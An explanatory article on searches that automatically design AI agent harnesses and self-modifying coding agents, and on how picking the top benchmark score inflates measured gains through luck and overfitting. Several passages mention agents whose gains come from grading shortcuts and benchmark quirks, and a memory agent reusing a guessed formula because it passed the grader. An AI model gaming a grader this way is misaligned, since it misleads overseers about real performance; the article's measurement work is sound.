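# Choosing AI agent designs by benchmark score, and the gap between score and real-world performance

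## How does an automated search choose agent designs by benchmark score?

In automated agent design, a program rather than an engineer builds an AI agent by writing and testing the software around a language model. The program produces many versions of that software, runs each on a benchmark (a fixed collection of tasks that are graded automatically) and keeps the versions that score best. Much of the work since 2024 concerns coding agents, partly because they can also rewrite their own code. A high score is hard to interpret because the winning version may be a better design, but it may also have had lucky runs or suit the benchmark's tasks and little else.

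### Agents, harnesses and the tasks that test them

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when other software lets it act over several steps to complete a task. That software writes the model's instructions, gives it tools such as a command line, stores what it has found so far and determines when it stops. Everything around the model except its weights, the numbers fixed by training, is usually called the harness, or the scaffold in older papers. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that uses the older term, notes that changing the scaffold is typically faster and easier to reverse than changing the model. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which changing the harness around one fixed model made a sixfold difference on the same benchmark.

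SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, which human reviewers filtered so that every problem has a solution. Suppose one problem is a report that a date-parsing function crashes when the input is empty. The agent receives the report and the project's code, looks through the files, edits the function and returns the changed code. The benchmark then runs tests on that code, and the reward is 1 if they pass and 0 otherwise. Among other things, the harness determines whether the model receives a whole file or twenty lines of it, and whether it gets a second attempt after a failed one. The same model may therefore fix the bug under one harness but not under another.

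It also matters which set of tasks the date-parsing problem belongs to. If it is in the search set, the program that writes new harnesses can use its results, which show whether each earlier harness fixed the bug and usually how. If it is in the validation set, its results are used only to choose among the finished harnesses. If it is in the held-out test set, the experimenters run it only after the final choice, so it influences neither step. The chosen harness's improvement in score over the starting harness is a search-set gain or a held-out gain, depending on which set the experimenters measured it on. Papers do not always use these terms in the same way. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) use the term "validation set" for 20 puzzles that served as a search set, because their scores steered one of the searches. They kept 60 other puzzles for the final test.

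### The loop and its selection rule

Most of these systems share one loop, a design search. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes its general form. The loop needs a fixed model, a starting harness, a search set and a proposer, which is the agent that writes new harnesses. The proposer may run on the same model as the agent being tested or on a stronger one.

1. The program runs the starting harness on the search set and stores the scores and the traces, which are the logs of everything the model wrote, every tool it used and every result it got back.
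2. The proposer reads some or all of this history and writes a few new harnesses, the candidates.
3. The program discards candidates that do not run.
4. It runs the remaining candidates on the search set and adds their code, scores and traces to the history.
5. After a fixed number of rounds it returns the best candidate.

"Best" has an exact meaning. Let $\tau_{H,x}$ be the trace of one attempt at task $x$ with harness $H$, and let $r$ be the reward for that attempt. The score of the harness on a set of tasks $X$ is its mean reward:

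$$S_X(H) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} r(x, \tau_{H,x})$$

With pass-or-fail grading this is simply the share of tasks solved. The search then returns

$$\hat{H} = \arg\max_{H \in \mathcal{H}_{\text{eval}}} S_{X_{\text{search}}}(H)$$

where $\mathcal{H}_{\text{eval}}$ is the pool of all harnesses that the program has run, the starting one included, and "arg max" means the member of the pool with the largest score.

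The aim of the exercise is something else. Lee and colleagues define it as finding the harness that would earn the most on average over all the tasks the agent might meet, and not only those in the search set. Write $D$ for that whole distribution of tasks and $Q(H)$ for the true quality of a harness. Then the search is really after the harness with the largest

$$Q(H) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x, \tau_{H,x}) \,\big|\, x\,\big]\Big]$$

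The inner average runs over repeated attempts at one task, because a language model rarely acts the same way twice, and the outer average runs over tasks. The selection rule replaces both averages with a sample, using the tasks that happen to be in the search set and the attempts the model happened to make at them.

Searches use a small sample of tasks because runs are expensive. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* that the number of runs is the number of candidates multiplied by the number of tasks. A search over 60 candidates with 50 tasks takes 3,000 runs, each of which may involve dozens of calls to a model. With 50 tasks, solving one more bug raises a candidate's score by two percentage points.

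Ren and colleagues call the whole family "evaluate-and-select" and define it more loosely than the formula above. The rule may involve chance, may depend on novelty or cost, and need not pick the top scorer. This matters because a search makes two kinds of choice. During the loop it chooses parents, the earlier candidates it will develop new ones from, and at the end it chooses what to return. The systems below differ most in how they choose parents.

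### How the main systems fill in the loop

Hu and colleagues borrowed three terms from older work on automated machine learning to describe the problem: a search space (which agents the method can express), a search algorithm and an evaluation function. Their method, Meta Agent Search, uses Python code as the search space, so the search can vary an agent's prompts, tools and order of steps together. A "meta agent" receives an archive of earlier agents with their scores, which starts with well-known hand-made designs, such as one that asks the model to reason step by step before it answers. The meta agent describes a new idea in words, writes it as a single function and checks twice that the idea is novel. The program then runs the new agent, gives the meta agent up to five chances to repair errors, and adds the agent and its score to the archive. The only guidance on which earlier agents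 to build on is an instruction to learn from the archive and produce something interestingly new. The best agents beat the hand-made designs by 13.6 points out of 100 on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and by 14.4% in accuracy on MGSM, a set of mathematics problems.

In that method the meta agent never changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead has a coding agent edit its own source code, and the edited version makes the next edit. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Because such proofs are impractical, the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on benchmark scores.

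The search starts from one simple agent with a command line and a file editor. In each of 80 rounds, it draws a parent from an archive, with better odds for agents that have higher scores and fewer working children. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes one new feature and adds it to its own code to produce a child. The child enters the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Zhang and colleagues consider this tolerance essential. In the lineage of the best agent from their main run, performance dipped twice before rising again. The search added features such as an editor that can show selected lines of a file, and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and asks a model to pick the best.

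To save money, and because scores are noisy, the program tests in stages. It tests a new agent on 10 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and then on 50 more. Only an agent that solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks in the archive's top two is tested on more tasks, for a total of 200. On these subsets, success rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model. A second run used Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages. Zhang and colleagues compared the same two agents on the 50 exercises that guided the search, where the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, and on the full benchmark, where it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gain was 24.0 points on the search exercises but 16.5 on the full benchmark, even though the full benchmark includes those 50 exercises. The difference could come from luck or from fitting to the 50 exercises, but either way it shows that a search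 score can overstate a real improvement. Zhang and colleagues describe benchmark gains as "necessary but insufficient".

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, object to the way that system chooses parents. A high-scoring agent can have unproductive descendants, they argue, while a mediocre one can start a line that goes on improving. They therefore judge an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor together with all its descendants. If $n^C_{\text{success}}(a)$ and $n^C_{\text{failure}}(a)$ count the passed and failed tasks across the clade of agent $a$, its value as a parent is

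$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{n^C_{\text{success}}(a)}{n^C_{\text{success}}(a) + n^C_{\text{failure}}(a)}$$

An agent that passed 6 of its own 10 tasks, but whose descendants passed only 20 of 50, gets a clade estimate of 26 out of 60, or 43%. The search then draws a plausible success rate for each agent at random, from a range that is wide when there are few results and narrow when there are many. It develops the agent with the highest draw, which is not always the one with the highest estimate. Wang and colleagues compared such estimates with the best result that later appeared among each agent's descendants. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was 0.78 for the clade estimate, with agents weighted by how often the program had tested them, against 0.29 for the measure the Darwin Gödel Machine uses to choose agents.

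The Huxley-Gödel Machine also changes how the final agent is chosen. It ranks agents by a percentile of the distribution of success rates that fit their results, and a low percentile penalises agents tested on few tasks. Choosing the highest observed success rate would favour an agent that passed 3 tasks out of 3 over one that passed 45 out of 60, at 100% against 75%. At the first percentile, the same agents score roughly 32% and 60%, because a rather poor agent could also pass three tasks out of three.

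In a direct comparison, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine started with the same agent, which solved 40.0% of the 60 tasks, and each was limited to 800 task runs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% (34 tasks) and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% (32 tasks), a lead too small to be strong evidence that its method searches better. A longer search of 8,000 runs over all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, with GPT-5 mini as the model, raised the success rate from 53.2% to 61.4%. A search on Polyglot raised it from 20.3% to 30.5%. The SWE-bench Verified scores come from the same tasks the search ran on. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that leaderboard agents, whether designed by people or machines, may overfit the benchmark, and they also tested their winning agent on other sets of tasks.

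Meta-Harness drops the parent rule. Each candidate gets a folder with its code, scores and full traces, and the proposer chooses what to read and what to build on. The proposer is Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.6. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per round. Lee and colleagues think earlier methods give the proposer too little evidence. They estimate that those methods use 100 to 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of feedback at each step, whereas running one harness can generate up to 10 million. In a text classification test, when the proposer saw earlier code and scores but no traces, the median candidate reached 34.6% accuracy and the best 41.3%. Adding written summaries of the traces did not help (34.9% and 38.7%). With the traces themselves, the median was 50.0% and the best 56.7%.

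Lee and colleagues tested the new harness on three classification problems, using test sets they had held back until the end. Its accuracy averaged 48.6%, against 40.9% for the best hand-designed harness, and it gave the model less than a quarter as much text. Accuracy rose from 29% to 45% at predicting criminal charges from case descriptions and from 77.8% to 86.8% at naming diseases from symptoms, but fell from 16% to 14% at predicting the ingredients of a chemical reaction. On 200 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, one discovered harness raised scores by an average of 4.7 points across five models that the search had not used. On TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of command-line work, another ranked first among the reported agents that run on Claude Haiku 4.5.

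Other systems search over much less than a whole harness. GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) edits only prompts. A model reads traces of earlier attempts, describes in plain language what went wrong and proposes a revised prompt. GEPA keeps a Pareto frontier, the set of prompts that no other prompt beats on every count, and combines lessons from them, so a prompt with a middling average score can still contribute what it does well. Its developers report that across six tasks it beat GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights, by 6% on average and by up to 20%, with as little as one thirty-fifth of the trial runs. They also report that it beat MIPROv2, the strongest earlier prompt optimiser, by more than 10%.

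SkillOpt edits a skill file, a document of written advice that the agent consults while working. A separate model uses scored attempts to make edits of limited size, without changing the control code. Ding and colleagues ran SkillOpt on six pairings of model and benchmark and found statistically significant search-set gains in three. The small model Qwen3.5-4B gained 46.2 points on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, and 45.7 points on LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research-level mathematics. Another small model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, where a larger model gained nothing. Neither model tested on a creativity benchmark changed significantly. The LiveMath gain amounts to 16 questions in a search set of only 35, and Ding and colleagues attribute most of it to a quirk in how the questions were written.

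These headline figures cannot be used to rank the systems, because each depends on the model, the starting agent and the tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine has produced at least three different gains on problems of the SWE-bench type: 30.0 points in the original work, 13.3 in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, and 26.7 when Ren and colleagues ran it with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark. In that last experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised the score from 60.0% to 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised it to 88.3%, averaged over three searches each. On two other coding benchmarks, however, the resulting agents scored within about a point of the starting agent.

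### From the winning score to performance in use

Suppose that a search returns a harness with a score of 60%, and that a company which then adopts the agent finds it completes 40% of the jobs its engineers hand over. It helps to divide the 20 missing points into four parts. Let $\hat{S}$ be the measured score on the search set and $R$ the success rate in real work. Between them lie three quantities that nobody observes directly: $S$, the average that the same harness would get on the search set over very many repeats; $B$, its average on fresh tasks of the same kind under the same grading; and $C$, what $B$ would be if the benchmark had no faults. Then

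$$\hat{S} - R = (\hat{S} - S) + (S - B) + (B - C) + (C - R)$$

The identity holds for any numbers because the middle terms cancel. It separates the arguments but doesn't measure how large any part is.

The first part is luck. The model happened to find the date-parsing bug on the day of the test and would have missed it on another day. Every candidate has good and bad runs, but a search that keeps the top scorer tends to keep one whose runs went well, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

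The second part is overfitting, which means the harness becomes fitted to the particular tasks in the search set. After many rounds it may contain advice such as "look in the utilities folder first", which is sound for the projects in that set and useless elsewhere. Testing the harness on new tasks will reveal this, but repeating the runs on the same tasks will not, because the advice works on them every time.

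The third part comes from faults in the benchmark. The tests may accept a repair that does not fix the bug, or the model's training data may have included the published fix (known as contamination). This part can also be negative, because tests that reject correct repairs make an agent's score too low.

The fourth part would remain even with a perfect benchmark. An engineer's request is often vaguer than a written bug report and may come without tests, and colleagues can still decline to merge a change that passes every test.

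The parts overlap. The quirk in LiveMath is a fault in the benchmark, and a harness that exploits it has also fitted itself to the tasks. The benchmark's test questions have the same quirk, so the trick would also raise the score on a held-out test and look like progress. Extra computation fits the scheme only loosely. A harness that makes ten attempts at every bug may well solve more bugs in real work too, so its advantage may carry over. But the design may not deserve the credit, since the old harness might have done as well with ten attempts.

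## How much of the winning design's score is luck?

The luck in a measured score, $\hat{S} - S$, comes from evaluation noise, the variation in score when an agent repeats the same tasks with the same harness. Its size depends on how many tasks the agent solves only some of the time. If it solves task $j$ with probability $p_j$, and separate attempts are independent, the variance of its score on $n$ tasks is

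$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j(1-p_j)$$

Tasks that the agent always solves or never solves add nothing to this sum, and tasks it solves half the time add the most. Suppose a search set has 50 tasks, of which the agent solves 20 with probability 0.5 and always or never solves each of the other 30. The number of solved tasks then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20 \times 0.25} \approx 2.2$, so $\sigma$ is about 4.5 percentage points. An agent whose long-run average is 60% will score between 51% and 69% in about 19 of 20 tests.

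Luck is as likely to raise a single design's score as to lower it. But when a search scores many candidates and keeps the highest, the winning score is more likely to be too high than too low.

### How choosing the best score inflates it

Suppose that a search has produced $K$ candidates and that they are all equally good, with the same long-run average $S$ on the search set. Each measured score is $\hat{S}_k = S + \varepsilon_k$, where the error $\varepsilon_k$ has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The largest of $K$ standard normal draws lies below $z$ only if all of them do, which has probability $\Phi(z)^K$. Its expected value is therefore

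$$\kappa_K = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,K\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{K-1}\,dz$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. This comes to 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The expected score of the winner is $S + \sigma\kappa_K$. With 20 candidates and evaluation noise of 4.5 points, the winner appears $4.5 \times 1.87 \approx 8.4$ points better than it is, although no candidate is better than any other.

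The exact figure assumes normally distributed errors, but the winner's score can be inflated under other distributions too. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) proves that the largest possible inflation for independent errors of any distribution is $\sqrt{(K-1)/(2K)}$ times the square root of the summed variances. For $K = 20$ candidates, each with a noise standard deviation of 4.5 points, the limit is 13.9 points.

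Real candidates differ in quality. Let their true scores have a normal distribution around an average $m$ with standard deviation $s$. Measured scores then spread more widely than true ones, with standard deviation $\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$, and the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is $\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$. To find out how much of that lead is real, take any candidate with measured score $\hat{S}_k$. The best estimate of its true score is

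$$\mathbb{E}[S_k \mid \hat{S}_k] = m + h^2(\hat{S}_k - m), \qquad h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

The fraction $h^2$ is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences. The formula also applies to the winner, because the search picks it using only the measured scores.

If true quality has a standard deviation of 2 points and the noise still has one of 4.5, then $h^2 = 4/24.25 \approx 0.165$. The winner of 20 candidates scores 9.2 points above the average, but its true quality is only 1.5 points above average, and the other 7.7 points are luck. The truly best candidate is about 3.7 points better than average, on average across searches, so the search finds a design that is better than average but usually not the best. Between two candidates picked at random, the higher scorer is better about 63% of the time.

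A winning harness that is truly 1.5 points better than the average candidate can still be worse than the starting harness. If the average candidate is 3 points worse than the starting harness, the winner will appear to be about 6.2 points better than the starting harness but will actually be 1.5 points worse.

Repeating the evaluation helps, since the average of $r$ runs has a noise of only $\sigma/\sqrt{r}$. For the same 20 candidates:

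| Runs of the search set per candidate | Noise in the average (points) | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

Measuring candidates more carefully lowers the measured lead but raises the true lead. Writing more candidates raises the true lead less. With 100 candidates tested once each, the measured lead grows to 12.3 points and the true lead to only 2.0. Testing 20 candidates five times each uses the same 100 evaluations and gives a true lead of 2.6.

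*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect outside AI, when managers estimate the value of several projects and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen project will on average be worth less than estimated. Smith and Winkler recommend "disciplined skepticism", meaning Bayesian adjustment of the estimates. Multiplying the winner's lead by $h^2$ is an adjustment of this kind. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the original numbers but kept the finding that the shortfall shrinks as the true values move further apart. Likewise, if the candidates' true quality had a standard deviation of 4.5 points instead of 2, the luck in the winner's lead would drop from 7.7 points to 5.9.

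### Comparing each candidate with the current harness

Many searches do not rank 20 candidates at once. They hold one current version, the incumbent, write a few changes to it and keep the best change if it scores higher. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapted the calculation to this case. They write the measured gain of candidate $k$ over the incumbent as

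$$\hat{\Delta}_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the true gain. The error $c$ is the same for all candidates in a round, because they all face the same incumbent on the same tasks: if the incumbent had an unlucky run, every candidate looks better than it should. The error $\eta_k$ belongs to one candidate. Only $\eta_k$ can change which candidate wins, so only $\eta_k$ contributes to the winner's curse. Let $e_\eta$ be its standard deviation. It follows from Proposition 1 of the paper that the measured gain of the top-scoring candidate exceeds its true gain by an average of

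$$\kappa_K\,\frac{e_\eta^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e_\eta^2}} + \mathbb{E}[c]$$

On a fresh set of tasks, $\mathbb{E}[c]$ is zero. With 20 candidates, $s = 2$ and $e_\eta = 4.5$, the formula gives the 7.7 points of luck from the example above.

Shared errors are one reason to test all candidates on the same tasks. Viakhirev and colleagues compared eight ways of prompting one language model, with a budget of 64 test questions. When all eight answered the same 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge and reasoning benchmark, the best score was 3.1 points too high on average. When each had its own eight questions, the best score was 18.9 points too high. Across all the selection problems they tried, sharing questions reduced the inflation by a median factor of 4.9. This is partly because each candidate answers more questions, and partly because a hard set of questions is hard for every candidate.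 Sharing tasks helps less with agents, because luck still affects each candidate's own attempts at a task.

A keep-if-better rule adds a further bias. Suppose a change makes the harness 4.5 points worse and the noise in the comparison is also 4.5 points. The rule will still accept it about 16% of the time, when luck outweighs the damage. In those cases the error averages about 6.9 points, so the measured gain averages 2.4 points even though the change caused a loss of 4.5. Bad changes are common. In Hu and Tang's experiments, small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, classifying bank customers' messages and solving school mathematics problems. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace.

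Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses and tests before running the main experiment. Each round of the search produced four rewrites of the instruction, and the same $n$ questions guided every round. They then scored the final instruction on 600 held-out questions. When $n$ was 16, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the guiding questions than on the held-out ones, depending on the task and model. The gap shrank to 1 to 5 points when $n$ was 256. A larger set also led to better instructions on the question-sorting task, where the smaller model's held-out gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but it did not clearly improve results in mathematics.

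The prompt optimiser GEPA showed a similar gap when Hu and Tang ran it with 16 validation questions, starting from a prompt that was already good. It recorded improvements of 25 points on each of two tasks, but the held-out gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. This does not discredit GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets, but it shows that the gains in the optimiser's own log can be much larger than the held-out gains.

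Unlike in the coin flips described above, an instruction's luck in these experiments came mainly from which questions the set contained, because Hu and Tang set the models to answer almost deterministically. Asking the same questions again would not have exposed this luck. In the four-part division of $\hat{S} - R$, it falls under $S - B$, along with overfitting. The arithmetic is the same for both kinds of luck. Hu and Tang tested no agents, but they expect the curse to be larger for agents because random variation in each attempt adds noise that differs between candidates.

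### How noisy agent searches are

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of measurements on agents. It covers 1,030 independent searches and over 2.1 million test runs, using seven search methods with six models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Four of the methods write text for the agent: GEPA, SkillOpt-Lite, Trace2Skill (which turns traces into a skill file) and ReasoningBank (which stores lessons in a memory). The other three, including Meta-Harness, edit more of the harness, and two of them edit its code.

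The four benchmarks were ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), SpreadsheetBench, OfficeQA (questions about US Treasury bulletins) and Terminal-Bench (command-line work). For each combination of method, model and benchmark, Zeng and colleagues repeated the whole search at least eight times and tested each resulting harness eight or 16 times on held-out tasks, while most researchers search and test only once.

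The repeats make it possible to separate two sources of variation. If $A$ is the harness that a search happens to produce and $\hat{Y}$ its score in one test, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{Y}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_A\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat{Y}\mid A)\big]}_{\sigma^2} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_A\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat{Y}\mid A]\big)}_{\tau^2}$$

The evaluation noise, $\sigma^2$, was estimated from repeated tests of the same harness. The run-to-run variance, $\tau^2$, measures how much the harnesses produced by repeats of the same search really differ in quality. Zeng and colleagues estimated it by taking the variance between the harnesses' average scores and subtracting the noise left in those averages.

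The noise $\sigma$ was between 1.0 and 3.7 points on three of the benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, which had 53 test tasks, it reached 4.5, the value in the worked example. The searches there used only 18 tasks for writing candidates and 18 for choosing among them, and noise of 4 points on 53 tasks corresponds to about 7 points on 18 similar ones. The run-to-run variation $\tau$ differed more from case to case. For ReasoningBank with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Terminal-Bench, it was zero, meaning that the harnesses from repeated searches differed no more than noise alone would explain. For Meta-Harness with the small model GPT-5.4 nano on OfficeQA, it was 12.3 points, so a single run of that search would be a poor guide to how well it usually does.

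These two numbers determine how many searches a fair comparison of two methods needs. If each method runs $N$ times, with one test per resulting harness, the difference between their averages has variance $2(\tau^2+\sigma^2)/N$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, $\Delta$ must be at least $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$ standard errors. Solving for $N$ gives

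$$N \ge 2\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta}}{\Delta}\right)^2(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$$

with $z_{1-\alpha/2} = 1.96$ and $z_{1-\beta} = 0.84$.

Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from the main tables of nine papers to see how large a difference researchers claim. The new method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and half of the margins were between 1.2 and 6.6 points. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine in their direct comparison was about the same size, at two tasks out of 60, or 3.3 points. None of the 171 results included a variance estimate, and only six were averages over more than one search.

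On Terminal-Bench, the score from a single search tested once typically has a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, so detecting a 3.4-point difference takes 23 searches per method. One search uses about 43 million tokens, so 23 would use nearly a billion before any testing of the results. Testing each result repeatedly takes less compute than running new searches, and it reduces the number of searches needed by shrinking $\sigma^2$, though it does not change $\tau^2$.

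| Benchmark | Searches per method to detect 3.4 points, one test each | The same with many tests of each harness | Chance that one search per method, tested once, picks the best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 5 | 1 | 67% |
| OfficeQA | 10 | 5 | 51% |
| ALFWorld | 19 | 9 | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench | 23 | 3 | 33% |

For the last column, Zeng and colleagues repeatedly drew one search and one test at random for each of the four text-writing methods, and checked how often the top scorer was also the method with the best average over all its searches. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so on Terminal-Bench a typical results table does little better than guessing. Picking the wrong method there does little harm, though, because with DeepSeek-V4-Flash even the best method was only about one point ahead of the unmodified agent.

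Some searches improve a benchmark score by 10 to 40 points. Luck can't plausibly explain gains that large, but Zeng and colleagues attribute most of the largest ones to shortcuts in the grading.

### Can a search recognise its own good candidates?

Zeng and colleagues argue that searches for a better harness stall mainly because they fail to identify the better harnesses they write, rather than because they never write one. They define an evaluation's resolution as the smallest true improvement it can reliably distinguish from noise, and claim that most available improvements are smaller than that.

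Zeng and colleagues first checked whether good candidate skill files exist. A model wrote 100 skill files after studying traces from ten Terminal-Bench tasks. They then ran an agent with each file 16 times on each of ten other tasks, for 16,000 runs in all. The agent succeeded in 49.2% of runs with the average file, 57.5% with the best and 41.9% with the worst.

The best file's lead of 8.3 points is the largest of 100 noisy measurements, so the winner's curse applies to it too. An average over 160 pass-or-fail runs can have a standard error of up to 4.0 points. With an error that large, the luckiest of 100 identical files would appear 9.9 points better than average.

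A comparison with simulated data gives better evidence. Zeng and colleagues estimated how often the agent would succeed if it could use the best file for each task. The estimate rose from 49.2% with one random file to 61.8% with 100 to choose from. When they applied the same estimator to simulated pools in which all files were equally good, the rate still rose to 58.4%, so about 3.4 points of the apparent 12.6-point improvement reflect real differences between files. With other estimator settings, that figure ranged from 2.2 points, too little to separate clearly from chance, to 6.4. These estimates also assume that the agent can use a different file for each task, which a search that returns one harness doesn't allow. Useful candidates do seem to exist, but their advantage is only a few points, and the winner's curse does the most harm when advantages are that small.

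The next experiment tested whether common selection rules can identify the better skill files. It covered another 100 files and 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. The rules used the result of one run per file on a task, and the remaining seven or more runs measured the file's true quality. A rule that prefers the higher score chose the better of two files 49.7% of the time. The rules that GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite use, with two runs per file, were right 48.6% of the time. Files that made the agent perform worse than it did without them made up 30.5% of the pool and 62.1% of the files that the score-based rule accepted, but the second figure is so uncertain that the rule may be no worse than chance.

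Simple arithmetic explains much of this. If two files have success rates on a task that differ by $d$, a rule that compares one pass or fail from each and breaks ties at random picks the better file with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{d}{2}$. A 10-point difference gives only 55%. A real search adds up results over its whole search set, so it should do somewhat better, like the 63% in the worked example. The result for language models used as judges is harder to explain this way, because they read the full trace of a run, which contains far more information than a pass or fail, and were still right in only 45% to 49% of pairs.

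To measure the effect on complete searches, Zeng and colleagues went back to SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA on Terminal-Bench, with eight searches for each of two models. They ran every accepted version eight more times on the same 18 validation tasks. The searches had recorded improvements of 6.9 to 9.0 points, but on re-evaluation the changes ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points.

The tasks were the same both times, so this drop cannot come from overfitting to particular tasks or from anything else that a rerun would reproduce. It directly measures $\hat{S} - S$ and accounts for the whole recorded gain. Its size is also about what the formula predicts. SkillOpt-Lite made three proposals per search in this setting, which gives four versions counting the original. If all four are equally good and the noise on 18 tasks is about 7 points, the highest-scoring version should appear about 7 points better than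 the original.

Repeated searches also produced harnesses of different quality, though they all began with the same text. By the last round, the standard deviation in true quality was 2.0 to 4.9 points. Zeng and colleagues compare the process to a random walk, in which each accepted change is a step in a direction determined by luck.

A lucky score can also stall a search. If an ordinary version happens to score 80% in its only test, later versions have to beat 80%, and better ones may fail to. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. They found patterns consistent with it but could not isolate the cause. Zeng and colleagues saw it in traces of SkillOpt-Lite, where searches with one validation run per task stalled within four rounds. When they averaged 16 validation runs instead, the mean held-out score over 16 searches rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best harness's score rose from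 64.8% to 72.7%. If noise in selection were harmless, the extra runs should have made no difference. However, validation took 16 times as many runs, and the comparison covers only one method.

All the evidence about candidates comes from Terminal-Bench, the noisiest of the four benchmarks, and from changes to the text the agent reads, not to its code. The variance measurements and rankings cover all four benchmarks and three methods that edit the harness. The model's weights stayed fixed, so the results may not apply to methods that retrain the model. They also don't cover searches for a program that solves a problem directly, such as a faster routine for a graphics chip, where a deterministic score removes most of the noise. Stronger models might be more consistent, but in these experiments noise shrank mainly where a model already solved almost everything. On Terminal-Bench, it stayed at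 a median of 3.5 to 4.0 points for all three models tested.

### Agents that learn while they work

Luck can affect a design's score even without any selection. Some agents keep a memory and add to it after every task, so an accident on one task affects how they approach later ones. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) studied two methods for giving agents this kind of memory, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, the second of which saves step-by-step procedures from successful attempts. They ran agents using GPT-5 mini on three benchmarks of web browser tasks, three times for each setting.

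Results varied even without a memory. On 180 tasks in a copy of the code-hosting site GitLab, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 points without a memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. The standard deviation between runs was higher with a memory in 17 of the 24 combinations of method and task category, and more than 50% higher in 11. Three runs are very few for estimating a standard deviation. If memory had no effect and scores were normally distributed, an increase of more than 50% would still occur in about 31% of such comparisons, or seven of the 24. The pattern suggests that memory adds variation, but it doesn't establish how much.

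Ye and colleagues found a plausible mechanism by reading the agent's memories. In one group of tasks, the agent had to look up distances on a map website that sometimes failed to load. When it failed, the agent estimated the distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a globe, and occasionally the estimate passed the grader. The agent then saved the formula as a lesson and used it on later tasks instead of the website's route planner. Whether this happened depended on chance, and the earlier the formula entered the memory, the more often the agent retrieved it.

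Zeng and colleagues' results are consistent with an effect that varies by benchmark. They let ReasoningBank build its memory, froze that memory and tested it repeatedly, which separates differences between memories from noise in the test. The standard deviation between memories was at most 0.6 points on SpreadsheetBench but between 1.5 and 3.9 points on ALFWorld.

The average benefit Ye and colleagues measured was small in comparison. On WebArena, the benchmark that includes the GitLab tasks, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 54.8% to 56.3%, a difference not statistically significant with three runs ($p = 0.23$). Agent Workflow Memory lowered it by 0.7 points. The order of the tasks mattered more. In WebArena's default order, the early tasks are mostly easy, so an agent begins by collecting lessons from successes. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank's gain of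 1.5 points became a loss of 4.5 points.

Repeating the experiment any number of times in the default order would not have revealed this. Users will not sort their requests from easy to hard, so the shuffled result is probably the better guide to how such a memory would perform in practice. Giving the memory-writing step the grading criteria, browser error messages and clearer instructions recovered 31% of the loss, but the agent still did worse in both shuffled orders than with no memory.

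## Does repeated use of one benchmark cause overfitting?

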